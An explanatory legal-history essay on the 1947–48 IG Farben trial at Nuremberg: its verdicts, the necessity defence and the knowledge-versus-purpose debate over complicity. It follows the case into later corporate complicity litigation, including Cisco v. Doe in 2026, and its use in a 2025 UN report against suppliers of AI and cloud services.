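# The IG Farben trial as a precedent for technology companies' complicity in harms done with AI

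## The trial of 1947–48: charges, verdicts and reasons

The IG Farben trial, formally United States v. Carl Krauch et al., was the sixth of twelve trials that American military tribunals held at Nuremberg after the main trial of Nazi leaders. The defendants were 23 executives of IG Farben, Germany's dominant chemical company until 1945. In July 1948 the judges convicted 13 of them, for plundering businesses in occupied countries or for using slave labour, and acquitted ten. Since 2025 a United Nations report and several writers have cited the case as a precedent against companies that supply AI, cloud computing and surveillance systems to armies and police. How well the case supports their argument depends on which conduct the judges punished.

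### The company and its plant at Auschwitz

IG Farben is short for a German name meaning roughly "community of interests of the dyestuffs industries". According to the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), the company was formed in 1925, when the chemical firm BASF merged with five competitors. Its capital was more than three times that of all other major German chemical companies combined. By 1942 it employed 187,700 people and owned or held stakes in some 900 firms, more than half of them abroad. It made aspirin and Agfa film. Its chemists had also done much to develop the processes for making synthetic rubber, called buna, and for turning coal into motor fuel, both of great value to a country at war.

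A managing board, the Vorstand, ran the company and met about every six weeks. A separate supervisory board, the Aufsichtsrat, elected and removed the Vorstand's members and could inspect the books. A Technical Committee of leading scientists and engineers, under the Vorstand, dealt with requests for money for new plants. Individual Vorstand members ran the large works. Much of the trial depended on how much each of these people knew about what the others were doing.

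In November 1940 the Reich Economics Ministry approved a fourth buna plant and told Farben to find a site in Silesia. Otto Ambros, the Vorstand's rubber expert, recommended Auschwitz. The site had coal, water and suitable ground, and was out of reach of air attack from the west. It also had labour, including the prisoners of a concentration camp about seven kilometres away. Witnesses disagreed about how much the camp had influenced the choice. The judges concluded that it was an important factor, though perhaps not the deciding one, and that Farben had meant to use prisoners from the beginning. By October 1941 the camp was supplying 1,300 of the 2,700 workers on the building site.

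Farben instigated and paid for Monowitz, a separate labour camp for these prisoners, built across the road from the site in 1942. The SS, the Nazi Party force that ran both camps, sent prisoners who could no longer work to the gas chambers at Birkenau. Many prisoners kept working until they collapsed, for fear of being selected. The judges wrote that they "lived and labored under the shadow of extermination".

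### Why the Americans tried industrialists

During the war, American and Soviet leaders both saw the conflict partly as a war of economic conquest in which German big business had played a leading role. In *Capitalism's Victor's Justice*, Baars (2013) describes how American officials were already hunting for Farben's foreign holdings in the early 1940s, and argues that the wish to prosecute industrialists did much to bring about the later Nuremberg trials. The British showed less interest. In *The Nature of the Nazi State and the Question of International Criminal Responsibility*, Lustig (2011) quotes an American memo of February 1946 reporting that the British were doing nothing further about industrialists in their zone.

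So the Americans went ahead alone. Their prosecutors chose defendants to represent the main parts of the Nazi state: the SS, police and party officials, military leaders, and bankers and industrialists. From a long list of candidates, they picked three companies for what became the Industrialist trials: the steel and coal group Flick, IG Farben, and the steel and arms maker Krupp.

The legal basis was Control Council Law No. 10, which the four occupying powers issued on 20 December 1945. It made four things criminal: crimes against peace (starting or waging aggressive war), war crimes, crimes against humanity, and membership of an organisation that the main Nuremberg tribunal had declared criminal. The law also cast a wide net over helpers. A person was guilty who had

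- committed the crime as a principal;
- been an accessory to it, or ordered or abetted it;
- taken "a consenting part" in it;
- been connected with plans or enterprises involving it; or
- belonged to an organisation or group connected with it.

For crimes against peace, a further clause covered anyone who had held a high position in financial, industrial or economic life. Taken literally, it would have made most of Farben's board guilty because of their positions. The prosecutors disclaimed that reading, and the judges rejected guilt by position on every count. The company itself was not a defendant. To convict a member of the Vorstand of a crime the company had committed, the prosecution had to prove that he took part in it, or knew of it and authorised or approved it.

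### The verdicts

The trial opened on 27 August 1947 and took 152 court days. The indictment had five counts.

| Count | Charge | Defendants charged | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Planning, preparing and waging aggressive war | 23 | 0 |
| Two | Plunder and spoliation in occupied countries | 23 | 9 |
| Three | Slave labour and mistreatment of enslaved people | 23 | 5 |
| Four | Membership of the SS | 3 | 0 |
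| Five | Conspiracy to commit crimes against peace | 23 | 0 |

Nine men were convicted on count two and five on count three, but the total was thirteen because Fritz ter Meer, the company's technical chief, was convicted on both. Ambros and Walter Duerrfeld, the engineer in charge at Auschwitz, received the heaviest sentences, eight years each. Ter Meer got seven. Carl Krauch, who chaired the supervisory board, and Heinrich Buetefisch, the fuels expert, got six. The men convicted only of plunder got between eighteen months and five years. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) gave the longest sentence as seven years, but the presiding judge read out sentences of eight. Everyone received credit for time in custody, and two of the convicted men were released at once.

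On aggressive war, the judges accepted that Farben's leaders had helped to rearm Germany, but did not find it proved that they had known this was for a war of aggression. On the charge of "waging" the war after it began, the judges reasoned that if making war materials was enough for guilt, the farmer who grew more food for the army and the housewife who saved fats for munitions were guilty too. They therefore limited the crime to those who had led the country into war and guided it, and placed the defendants among the "followers and not leaders".

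The conspiracy charge failed for the same reason. The judges quoted the US Supreme Court's view that a seller does not join a buyer's conspiracy by selling to him unless the seller knows of the conspiracy. Knowing that the buyer will use the goods illegally is not proof of that knowledge. Paul Hebert, the third judge, agreed to the acquittals on both counts but thought his colleagues had been far too lenient. He wrote that other judges might as easily have convicted on the same evidence.

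The judges acquitted all three men charged with SS membership on the facts of each case. One had only paid dues as a sponsor. Buetefisch held an honorary rank but had refused to take the oath or wear the uniform. The third had belonged to a riding unit, which the main Nuremberg tribunal had excluded from its ruling against the SS.

### A forced deal: Francolor

Most of the plunder that the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg punished was carried out through contracts. The Hague Regulations of 1907, the treaty rules on land warfare, protect private property under military occupation. The judges read them as allowing a foreign company to buy a business in occupied territory if the owner freely agreed. If the company obtained that agreement by threats, or by exploiting the power of the occupying army, the purchase was a war crime even if the company paid a proper price. The presence of an army was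 not enough to prove pressure. The prosecution had to show that somebody applied pressure and that the pressure produced the deal.

The conviction of Hans Kugler illustrates the rule. Kugler was a sales director for dyes and had no seat on the Vorstand. Before the war, Farben had shared the European dye market with three French producers under cartel agreements. After France's defeat in 1940, Farben delayed talks with them and meanwhile used its influence with the occupation authorities to hold back the licences and raw materials their factories needed. Kugler made the arrangements and secured official backing for a proposal to allow the French no relief "which might weaken the opponent's will to negotiate".

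By November the French had to ask for a meeting. At Wiesbaden, under the auspices of the German Armistice Commission, Farben's commercial head, Georg von Schnitzler, read out a demand for control of the French dye industry. A German ambassador warned the French what might happen if they left the question to the peace treaty. The French offered Farben a minority share in a joint sales company, and Farben refused. In March 1941 the Vichy government gave its approval and the French firms gave in. A new company, Francolor, took over their assets. Farben held 51 per cent of it and paid for its stake with its own shares, which the French could sell only to one another.

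The tribunal found four men guilty of this. Von Schnitzler and ter Meer had led the talks and signed the agreement. Hermann Schmitz, the chairman of the Vorstand, had received reports throughout and let the deal proceed, and Kugler had carried it out under the direction of two superiors. Other Vorstand members had also heard reports of the purchases abroad, but they were acquitted because the minutes were too brief to show whether they had learned that the owners were unwilling. The judges said they suspected that these members had known.

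The judges ruled that Farben's dealings with the French drug maker Rhône-Poulenc were not plunder, though they thought the conduct might deserve moral condemnation. Farben had won favourable agreements from the firm, partly through a possible threat to its raw materials. But the firm's factories lay in the part of France that Germany had not occupied, so Farben could not threaten it with military seizure.

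### Slave labour and the necessity defence

Count three also included charges over the poison gas Zyklon B and medical experiments, all of which failed. The remaining charge concerned forced labour, and nobody seriously denied that Farben had used it in many of its plants. Judges Shake and Morris, the majority, began from the position that using such labour is a crime unless the circumstances relieve the employer of responsibility. The defendants argued that theirs did, because the government set production quotas and controlled every worker in the country, so a manager could meet the quota only with the labour he was sent. The penalties for disobedience included imprisonment in a concentration camp and death.

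The majority largely believed the defendants on the facts. These judges thought the regime would have treated open refusal as sabotage, and they mentioned credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed a chance to make an example of a Farben executive.

Under both the charter of the main Nuremberg tribunal and Law No. 10, a government's order does not excuse a crime and can only reduce the punishment. But the judges of the main trial had added that the real test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible". The majority in the Farben trial took this to mean that an order is a complete defence when it leaves its recipient no moral choice.

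They then looked at how other courts had handled industrialists. In the Flick trial, four defendants had escaped conviction for slave labour on the ground of necessity. Friedrich Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss had not, because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had gone after orders for more railway wagons than the quota required and had then obtained Russian prisoners of war to build them. A French military tribunal had convicted the steel magnate Hermann Roechling, who had urged Berlin to draft young people from occupied countries. From these cases the majority derived their rule. The necessity defence is lost to anyone who

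- was himself responsible for the order's existence or for its execution;
- went beyond what the order required; or
- acted on his own initiative.

The Auschwitz project did not meet this test. The ministry had wanted a plant in Silesia, but nobody had compelled Farben to build at Auschwitz, and the judges called it a private project with considerable room for initiative. Ambros, Buetefisch and Duerrfeld had planned the site and arranged with the SS for prisoner labour. The judges convicted all three, even though Farben had given the workers extra soup at midday.

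Krauch's case was different because he also held a government post, from which he allocated labour across the chemical industry. In January 1944 he wrote in defence of his staff's "initiative" in procuring workers, including concentration camp inmates, and insisted that nobody should repress it. The evidence against ter Meer was mostly inference. He was Ambros's superior, had discussed the project with him at length, and had visited Auschwitz twice. He also testified that the camp's commandant, Rudolf Hoess, had not wanted to send prisoners to the building site. The judges used this against him, concluding that the workers "were not forced upon Farben."

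The other 15 Vorstand members on trial were acquitted of slave labour, though seven of them were convicted of plunder. Eight of the 15 ran plants and sat on the Technical Committee. The tribunal's majority found that these eight had used forced workers under government pressure and had not sought them out, so the defence of necessity applied to what happened at those plants. The remaining seven, including Schmitz, had known of forced labour in the company but had played no part in recruiting or allocating the workers.

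The majority acquitted members of the Technical Committee over Auschwitz for lack of knowledge, having ruled out necessity as a defence there. Farben was decentralised, and the judges said that each plant leader was generally uninformed about the details of other plants. Ambros had told the committee in April 1941 that prisoners were working on the site, but the prosecution had not proved that he told its members how Farben came to have them. The judges therefore found that these members had not knowingly approved a crime when they voted money for housing at Auschwitz.

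### Judge Hebert's dissent

Hebert filed his dissent on 28 December 1948, five months after the judgment. He agreed with the five convictions for slave labour and would also have convicted the 15 other defendants who sat on the Vorstand, leaving three men acquitted of that charge.

He first attacked the necessity defence itself. He pointed out that Law No. 10 treats a government's order only as mitigation, and that if coercion by a dictatorship were a full defence, Hitler alone would be responsible. This is not his best argument, because an order is different from a threat of death, and one can reject orders as a defence while still excusing people who acted under such a threat.

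His argument about the facts was stronger. He wrote that no defendant had credibly shown opposition to the use of forced labour, and that they took it to keep up production. One had testified that Farben did not object because "we simply did not have enough workers any longer". If the defendants wanted the labour anyway, threats can hardly explain why they used it. The majority never properly answered this point, and one of its own findings weakens its case. When the Gestapo decided to hang five Russians publicly at Farben's Bitterfeld plant, the management protested and withheld its cooperation. The judges counted this in the managers' favour because it carried considerable risk, but it also suggests that some forms of refusal were possible.

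Hebert also said that Farben had largely set its own quotas, since Krauch's office did the planning. This claim is more doubtful, because the tribunal found in the part of the judgment on plunder that Krauch had taken no active part in running Farben after 1936, and Hebert entered no reservation to that part.

The majority and Hebert disagreed about what a director had to know to be guilty over Auschwitz. The majority required him to know that his colleagues had actively sought prisoners. Hebert thought a director had taken "a consenting part" if he knew prisoners were there and kept approving the project. He considered that knowledge beyond dispute. The number of prisoners had grown from 700 in 1941 to over 7,000 by the end of 1943. Krauch had stated before the trial that the Vorstand had been told about the prisoners and had not protested. Seven of the defendants had visited the site.

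The majority's position is weakest on ter Meer. They called it unreasonable to suppose that Ambros had discussed transport, water and building materials with him but not labour. Hebert asked why it was any more reasonable to suppose that Ambros had left labour out of his reports to the board. The majority had some grounds for the distinction, since ter Meer had long private conversations with Ambros, whereas the board had reports whose contents nobody could reconstruct. A criminal court must give the accused the benefit of such a gap in the evidence, but this rule protects directors best when they keep poor minutes. Hebert also cited a 1904 Colorado case in which a court upheld an assistant mill superintendent's conviction over the employment of a child because he knew or should have known of it. That standard is much broader than his own findings required.

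### Leniency, release and return

Lustig attributes the judges' reasoning partly to their picture of the Nazi state. The prosecutors had drawn on the political scientist Franz Neumann, who described Nazi Germany as a disorderly alliance of competing powers in which big business was a partner of the party and the army. The judges instead saw an all-controlling state with companies as its subordinates. The judgment fits this explanation closely. Before accepting the necessity defence, the majority set out a series of quotations on the completeness of Hitler's dictatorship, but said very little about what Farben could obtain from it. Hebert, who stressed the company's influence, reached the opposite conclusion on the defence.

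Baars argues that the Cold War shaped the conduct and outcomes of the trials, as well as the early releases. In this account, the United States lost interest in disciplining German industry as the Cold War set in, and the idea that businessmen had helped to cause the war became mainly a Soviet argument. The claim is hard to test for the verdicts, since nothing in the judgment refers to this change and the majority's reasons can be assessed without it. It is more convincing for the releases, because the American administration decided those, not a court.

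On 31 January 1951 John McCloy, the US High Commissioner for Germany, freed a third of the remaining Nuremberg prisoners. Lustig counts the industrialists among the chief beneficiaries. By then, only the five Farben men convicted of slave labour could still have been serving sentences, because the terms of the eight convicted only of plunder, with credit for earlier custody, had all run out by May 1950. Baars notes that most of the convicted industrialists got their former positions back. In 1956 Ter Meer became chairman of the supervisory board of Bayer, one of the companies formed from the break-up of IG Farben.

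## What later courts made of the case, up to Cisco v. Doe in 2026

The men convicted of slave labour had put prisoners to work on their own company's building site. A company that sells a product to an army or a police force is less directly involved in any crime committed with it. The closest charge in the Farben trial concerned Zyklon B, the poison used in the gas chambers, and the judges acquitted the executives of it. A British court had already sentenced two men to death for selling the same product.

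### Two rulings on Zyklon B

Zyklon B was a pesticide made from prussic acid. The German army and the concentration camps bought it to kill lice, which spread typhus, and the SS also used it to murder prisoners. The pest-control company Degesch controlled its sale. Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, and three of the defendants, Wilhelm Mann, Heinrich Hoerlein and Carl Wurster, sat on its board.

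The US Military Tribunal Nuremberg accepted that the SS had received large quantities of the gas and had used it for mass killing. It acquitted the three men because the evidence did not show that they had much influence on Degesch's management or significant knowledge of how the SS used the gas. The judges reasoned that someone could know of the large deliveries to the camps without suspecting murder, because any place that held so many people in such crowded and dirty conditions needed insecticide.

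In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, the firm that sold Zyklon B east of the Elbe. Bruno Tesch owned the firm, Karl Weinbacher was his deputy and Joachim Drosihn was a technician. The prosecution charged them with supplying gas used to kill Allied nationals in the camps, "well knowing" that it was used for this. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher and acquitted Drosihn.

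British military courts gave no reasons for their verdicts. The nearest substitute is the summing-up by the judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, which the United Nations War Crimes Commission summarised in the first volume of its law reports. He told the court that it had to be sure the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused had known its purpose. The argument was mainly about what the accused had known. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described proposing the gas to army officers as a way to kill Jews, and offering to train SS men to use it. A former secretary said Tesch had told her that people were being gassed. Tesch denied any such knowledge.

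The case against Weinbacher depended more on his position. Tesch travelled for up to 200 days a year, and Weinbacher ran the firm with full authority while he was away. The prosecution also argued that the two men were evasive about the Auschwitz deliveries because they had realised the quantities were too large for delousing. The American judges later refused to draw a similar inference.

Much of the difference between the verdicts comes from the facts. Tesch and Weinbacher ran the business that made the deliveries, while Mann and his colleagues sat on the board of a company in which Farben held a share. No witness reported anyone telling Mann or his colleagues about the killing. But the American ruling is also favorable to sellers. If a product has an ordinary use that could explain even very large orders, the orders prove little about what the seller knew, and the prosecution needs a document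 or a witness.

Drosihn's acquittal rested on a separate question, whether he had been able to influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz. The judge advocate said that if Drosihn had not been able to, he could not be guilty, whatever he knew.

### Knowledge or purpose

Both courts asked what the sellers knew, not whether they wanted prisoners to die. Someone who sells for profit may have no wish either way. Under this knowledge standard, a helper is liable if they knew that their help would assist the crime. Under the stricter purpose standard, a helper is liable only if they meant to assist it.

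The American judges at Nuremberg did not apply the knowledge standard consistently. In the Ministries trial, which ended in 1949 and dealt mainly with senior government officials, another tribunal considered loans that the banker Karl Rasche had approved for SS businesses using slave labour. The judges found that he had known what the money was for, but they acquitted him on that charge, comparing lending money to selling any other commodity.

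Later international law contains both the knowledge standard and the purpose standard. In 1998 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, relying partly on the Hamburg verdict, ruled in Furundžija that a helper need only know that the help assists the crime. In the same year, governments adopted the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. It punishes a person who aids a crime "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime". A neighbouring clause covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, who need only act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group". Lawyers who cite the statute for the purpose standard often omit this clause.

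The choice mattered most in the United States, where foreigners were suing companies under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over breaches of international law. In *Khulumani v. Barclay National Bank* (2007), South African victims of apartheid sued dozens of companies that had done business with the regime. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let claims of aiding and abetting go forward, but its judges disagreed about the test. Judge Katzmann took the purpose standard from the Rome Statute, while Judge Hall preferred the knowledge standard of American tort law.

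Two years later the same court required proof of purpose in a case against Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company working in Sudan during the civil war. Talisman had helped build roads and improve airstrips that the Sudanese military also used, and had paid the government royalties. The judges accepted that the army had attacked civilians and that oil money had strengthened it. But they found no evidence that Talisman wanted the attacks, and said that if knowledge and ordinary business were enough for liability, private lawsuits could impose what amounted to sanctions on a country.

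Two cases about thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical that Saddam Hussein's government used to make mustard gas, show how much can depend on whether complicity requires knowledge or purpose. In 2005 a Dutch criminal court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling the chemical to Iraq, after finding that he had known what it was for. In 2011 an American appeals court applied the purpose standard to the manufacturer Alcolac and dismissed a suit by Kurdish victims because they had not alleged facts showing that the company intended the attacks.

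A strict purpose standard is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg verdict. Tesch and Weinbacher both sold gas to make money, and there was no evidence that Weinbacher was enthusiastic about the killing. The Second Circuit did allow judges to infer purpose from the circumstances, which might cover Tesch, who had proposed the method himself, according to the bookkeeper. But a seller who knows what the buyer is doing and only fills the orders would be liable under a knowledge standard and not under a strict purpose standard.

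### Why IG Farben itself was not a defendant

American courts also disagreed about whether international law applies to companies at all, and both sides cited IG Farben. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2010), the Second Circuit dismissed a suit by Nigerians who accused companies in the Shell group of helping the army suppress protests in the Ogoni region. The majority reasoned that international law had only ever held individuals liable. The majority's main historical example was Nuremberg, where the Americans tried Farben's leaders but did not charge the company, despite its notoriety.

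*Flomo v. Firestone* (2011) concerned child labour on a Liberian rubber plantation. The Allies had not tried Farben because they had dissolved it, and Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit appeals court in Chicago, said customary international law had given them the authority to do so. He added that even if no court had ever ruled against a company, that would prove little, since somebody always has to bring the first case. The children still lost, for lack of evidence that Firestone's conduct broke international law.

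The dissolution undermines the argument in *Kiobel*. In November 1945, nearly two years before the trial opened, the occupying powers had seized Farben's property in Germany under a law stating that the company had "knowingly and prominently" built up the country's capacity for war. Prosecutors had little reason to charge a company that the Allies already held and meant to break up. The US Military Tribunal Nuremberg also wrote that private parties, "including juristic persons" (legal entities such as companies), can break international law through plunder.

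Posner's reply has its own weakness, because occupying governments dissolved Farben without a court having heard its side. The indictment described the company as the "instrumentality" through which the defendants had acted, and the judges said they could not punish it because it was not before them. The dissolution is evidence that states thought they could act against a company for its part in a war, but it is not a precedent for convicting one.

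### Cisco v. Doe

The case that ended most of this litigation concerned surveillance technology. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, and relatives of members sued Cisco Systems, a Californian maker of network equipment, and two of its executives. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out their claims on 23 June 2026, before any court had heard evidence on whether they were true.

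Justice Sotomayor set out the allegations in her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court ruling. China's Communist Party banned Falun Gong organisations in 1999 and began a campaign of detention, forced labour and torture. It wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, to track the movement's members online. Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build it, so the party invited American companies to submit designs. According to the plaintiffs, Cisco's chief executive met China's president and supported the project's aims. Internal files called the believers "viruses", and brochures at Chinese trade shows advertised the company's products as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against them.

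The party chose Cisco in 2001. The plaintiffs say that engineers in the United States then built a system that analysed patterns of internet use to identify Falun Gong members, followed their traffic in real time and passed on the results. Officials allegedly used the stored information during torture, for instance by threatening a prisoner's relatives. Cisco has denied tailoring its products for repression. The Degesch board benefited from the argument that a pesticide's innocent use could explain a large order. If the allegations were true, Cisco could not use that argument, because a function designed to pick out the members of a banned religious movement has no innocent use.

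A district court dismissed the suit in 2014. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, revived most of it. Its judges held that international law recognised liability for aiding and abetting clearly enough to support a claim, and they adopted the knowledge standard. They also allowed a claim against the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture.

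Under *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), a plaintiff suing under the Alien Tort Statute had to show that the rule of international law in question was definite and widely accepted, and then that it was prudent for a court to allow the suit. In the Supreme Court, Cisco made no argument on the first step. It argued that the statute reached only a handful of wrongs known to the lawmakers of 1789, such as piracy and attacks on ambassadors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026).

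Business groups supported Cisco on similar grounds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, records a coalition brief of March 2025 arguing that the Alien Tort Statute allows no claims for aiding and abetting. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Cisco Systems v. Doe I* (2026) recounts the pro-business group's argument that the Ninth Circuit had ignored the limits on a court's power to create a right to sue. These arguments would protect a company regardless of how much it knew.

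On the other side, former US ambassadors for war crimes issues filed a brief that cited the IG Farben trial. According to the dissent, they described how the United States had promoted liability for aiding and abetting since Nuremberg, and argued that allowing such suits was "consonant with U. S. foreign policy interests". The history supports them on criminal law, but it does not settle who may create a right to claim damages in an American court, which was the deciding question in the case.

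In *Cisco v. Doe*, Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that only Congress may create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. She reasoned that such suits always touch on foreign relations, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to define offences against international law. The Court said its own authority to create such claims, "always described as slight, is more accurately described as nonexistent", and that it was closing "the door that *Sosa* cracked". By eight to one, it also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting. The Act does not mention aiding and abetting, and the majority took the word "subjects" to require a closer link between defendant and victim than a helper normally has.

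Sotomayor replied that the ruling overturned *Sosa* without admitting it. She thought the suit posed little danger to foreign relations because the US government had condemned the persecution for years and China had not asked the Court to stop the case. She also cited a count of 300 suits under the statute from its enactment to 2022, of which 52 had succeeded. The majority pointed out that other cases had ended in large settlements. Her objection on foreign relations is persuasive for Cisco's case, but the majority's argument about the powers of Congress does not depend on a danger to foreign relations.

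The ruling stops foreigners from using the Alien Tort Statute to bring new kinds of claim, both against suppliers and against the people who carried out torture or genocide. The Court left alone the three wrongs recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, victims can still sue an individual who committed or ordered torture. That Act has never applied to companies, so victims could sue Cisco itself only under the Alien Tort Statute.

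Former detainees in Iraq had won a judgment against the military contractor CACI over abuse by soldiers with whom its employees had allegedly conspired. In July 2026, CACI asked the appeals court to vacate that judgment, arguing that under *Cisco* the trial court had never had jurisdiction (CACI 2026).

The decision did not change international law or the criminal law. Sotomayor went too far when she wrote that everyone agreed Cisco would have broken international law if the allegations were true, because Cisco had only declined to argue the point and the majority did not discuss it. But nothing in the majority's reasoning suggests that knowingly helping a government to torture people is lawful. Prosecutors can still charge helpers where national law allows it, and Congress can create the missing right to sue, as it did in 2016 for US nationals injured in attacks by designated terrorist organisations.

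The Court also did not decide whether complicity requires knowledge or purpose. American judges will now have few chances to settle that question in civil suits, so the criminal courts of other countries matter more.

### The prosecutions of Lafarge and Lundin executives

On 13 April 2026, a Paris criminal court convicted the cement maker Lafarge, its former chief executive Bruno Lafont and seven other people of financing terrorism. Lafarge had kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war. According to the court, Lafarge's Syrian subsidiary paid 5,593,897 euros to Islamic State and two other armed groups in 2013 and 2014 (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *16e chambre correctionnelle*, 2026). The money bought safe passage for staff and trucks, among other things, and some of it went to suppliers the groups controlled.

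The judges said that the defendants had known where the money was going, and that this was enough for the offence even though they plainly did not share the groups' ideology. Lafont received six years in prison. The court held the company liable through the acts of its managers and gave it the maximum fine, 1.125 million euros. It also imposed a customs fine of 4.57 million euros, which the company must pay jointly with four of the managers.

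Lafarge's lawyers argued that the armed groups had extorted the money, a defence that resembles the Farben defendants' plea of necessity. The court found no sign of extortion in the company's emails. According to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), a report by Justice Info, the presiding judge said that Lafarge had kept "full decision-making autonomy" and could have closed the plant. She added that it had sought advantages from the arrangement, including protection from Turkish competitors. The Farben judges had rejected the necessity defence over Auschwitz for much the same reason, because the company had acted on its own initiative.

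The verdict is not final because Lafarge and the eight other defendants appealed, as Arab News' *Cement maker Lafarge appeals terrorism funding condemnation* reported. On 26 May the appeals court released Lafont and his former deputy, Christian Herrault, on bail and barred them from leaving mainland France, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026).

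Financing terrorism is a separate offence from helping to commit atrocities, so the conviction does little to establish whether Lafarge was complicit in the killings. A second French investigation concerns that complicity. In 2019 an appeals court cancelled the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity because it found that Lafarge had paid to keep the plant running, according to Opinio Juris' *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes* (2022). France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, reversed that decision in 2021. In the news site CounterVortex's paraphrase, it held that a person can be complicit without intending to be associated with the crimes. The court thus applied the knowledge standard to a company whose motive was commercial. The investigation was still open when the financing verdict came.

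The Swedish case arises from the same civil war as the suit against Talisman. Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former leaders of Lundin Oil, are accused of complicity in war crimes for asking Sudan's government to have its military secure an exploration field. Prosecutors say the men knew this meant seizing the area by force, ThePrint reported. The prosecution says the operation led to bombing, the killing of civilians and the burning of villages, according to Africanews' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan* (2026). Both men deny the charges. If prosecutors prove their account, the two did more than sell to an army, because they asked for the operation.

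The trial, the longest in Swedish history, ran from September 2023 to 28 May 2026. Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter (Arab News, *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan*, 2026). The judges had planned to rule on 3 December but needed more time to write the judgment, so the court postponed it to 17 February 2027 (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). Per E Samuelson, a defence lawyer, said that anything but a full acquittal was unthinkable (Johansson, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026).

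## How the trial is invoked against suppliers of AI, 2025–26

The fullest attempt to apply the Industrialist trials to technology companies concerns Israel's war in Gaza and its occupation of Palestinian territory. In mid-2025 Francesca Albanese, an independent expert who has been the UN special rapporteur on that territory since 2022, submitted *From Economy of Occupation to Economy of Genocide* (2025) to the Human Rights Council. In the report, which is not legally binding, she accused companies and institutions in eight sectors, from arms makers to universities, of enabling apartheid and genocide. She urged the International Criminal Court and national prosecutors to investigate companies and their executives.

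### What Albanese takes from the Industrialist trials

Albanese publicly called for evidence and received more than 200 submissions, which she used to build a database of 1,000 companies and other organisations. She sent her allegations to more than 45 of those named in the report, and 15 replied.

Albanese's main claim about the trials, made in one sentence, is that they "laid the groundwork" for holding executives responsible for international crimes. A footnote to that sentence cites the Farben judgment, and another version of *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (Albanese, 2025) names the trial in the sentence itself. The claim is correct, since the tribunal convicted 13 executives. But she does not mention the acquittals, including those of every defendant on the charges that concerned supplying a government at war.

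In a legal annex, Albanese writes that an executive is a criminal accomplice only if their help had a material effect on the crime and they had "actual or constructive knowledge" of it, meaning they knew or should have known. She adds that the International Criminal Court requires purpose instead. Her knowledge standard is broader than the one in the Farben judgment, where the majority acquitted board members whom it suspected of knowing about forced purchases abroad.

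She also writes that financial and managerial control over a company engaged in a crime is a sufficient basis for an executive's guilt. She relies on the indictment of Félicien Kabuga, a Rwandan businessman accused of financing the 1994 genocide, but an indictment contains prosecutors' allegations, not a court's findings. The Farben judges refused to treat executives as guilty because of their position alone, so the trial is a precedent against her on this point.

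Albanese cites the Farben case again to support the idea that companies themselves may be criminally liable under an emerging rule of customary law. But IG Farben itself was not a defendant. At most, she can rely on the tribunal's remark that legal entities can break international law through plunder.

Two of her broader arguments resemble charges that failed in 1948. She describes the economy behind the war as a "joint criminal enterprise", a term international courts use for a group carrying out a common criminal plan. The Farben prosecutors alleged a conspiracy, but the judges answered that a seller does not join the buyer's plan merely by selling.

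Albanese also argues that supporting an illegal occupation may be complicity in aggression. She relies on a July 2024 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, declared Israel's presence in the territory unlawful. But the Rome Statute limits the crime of aggression to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action. The Farben judges had similarly distinguished leaders from followers, and an ordinary supplier would not be liable under either test.

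### The allegations against technology companies

Albanese's report to the UN Human Rights Council combines known contracts with conclusions about how the Israeli authorities used the products.

| Company | Contract or reported link | What Albanese concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Amazon | A joint $1.2 billion contract of 2021, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government | They supplied critical cloud and AI services in October 2023, when the military's own cloud became overloaded |
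| Microsoft | Systems in use across the military since 2003, and in the police and prison service | It helped to fill the same gap in October 2023 |
| IBM | Operation of the population authority's central database since 2019 | The database, which holds biometric data on Palestinians, supports a discriminatory permit system |
| Palantir | A "strategic partnership" with Israel, announced in January 2024 | It probably supplied policing and battlefield software, and its executives knew of and intended Israel's unlawful use of force |

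Albanese's evidence is uneven. For the Nimbus and IBM contracts, she cites Israeli government announcements. Much of what she says about Microsoft comes from press investigations and campaigners, including the BDS movement, which organises boycotts of Israel. Her best evidence that the cloud services mattered in the war is a July 2024 talk in which an Israeli colonel called the technology "a weapon in every sense of the word" and named the suppliers. She does not connect any of these five companies' products to a particular attack or arrest. A prosecutor would have to make that connection, because the annex itself requires that the help had an effect on a crime.

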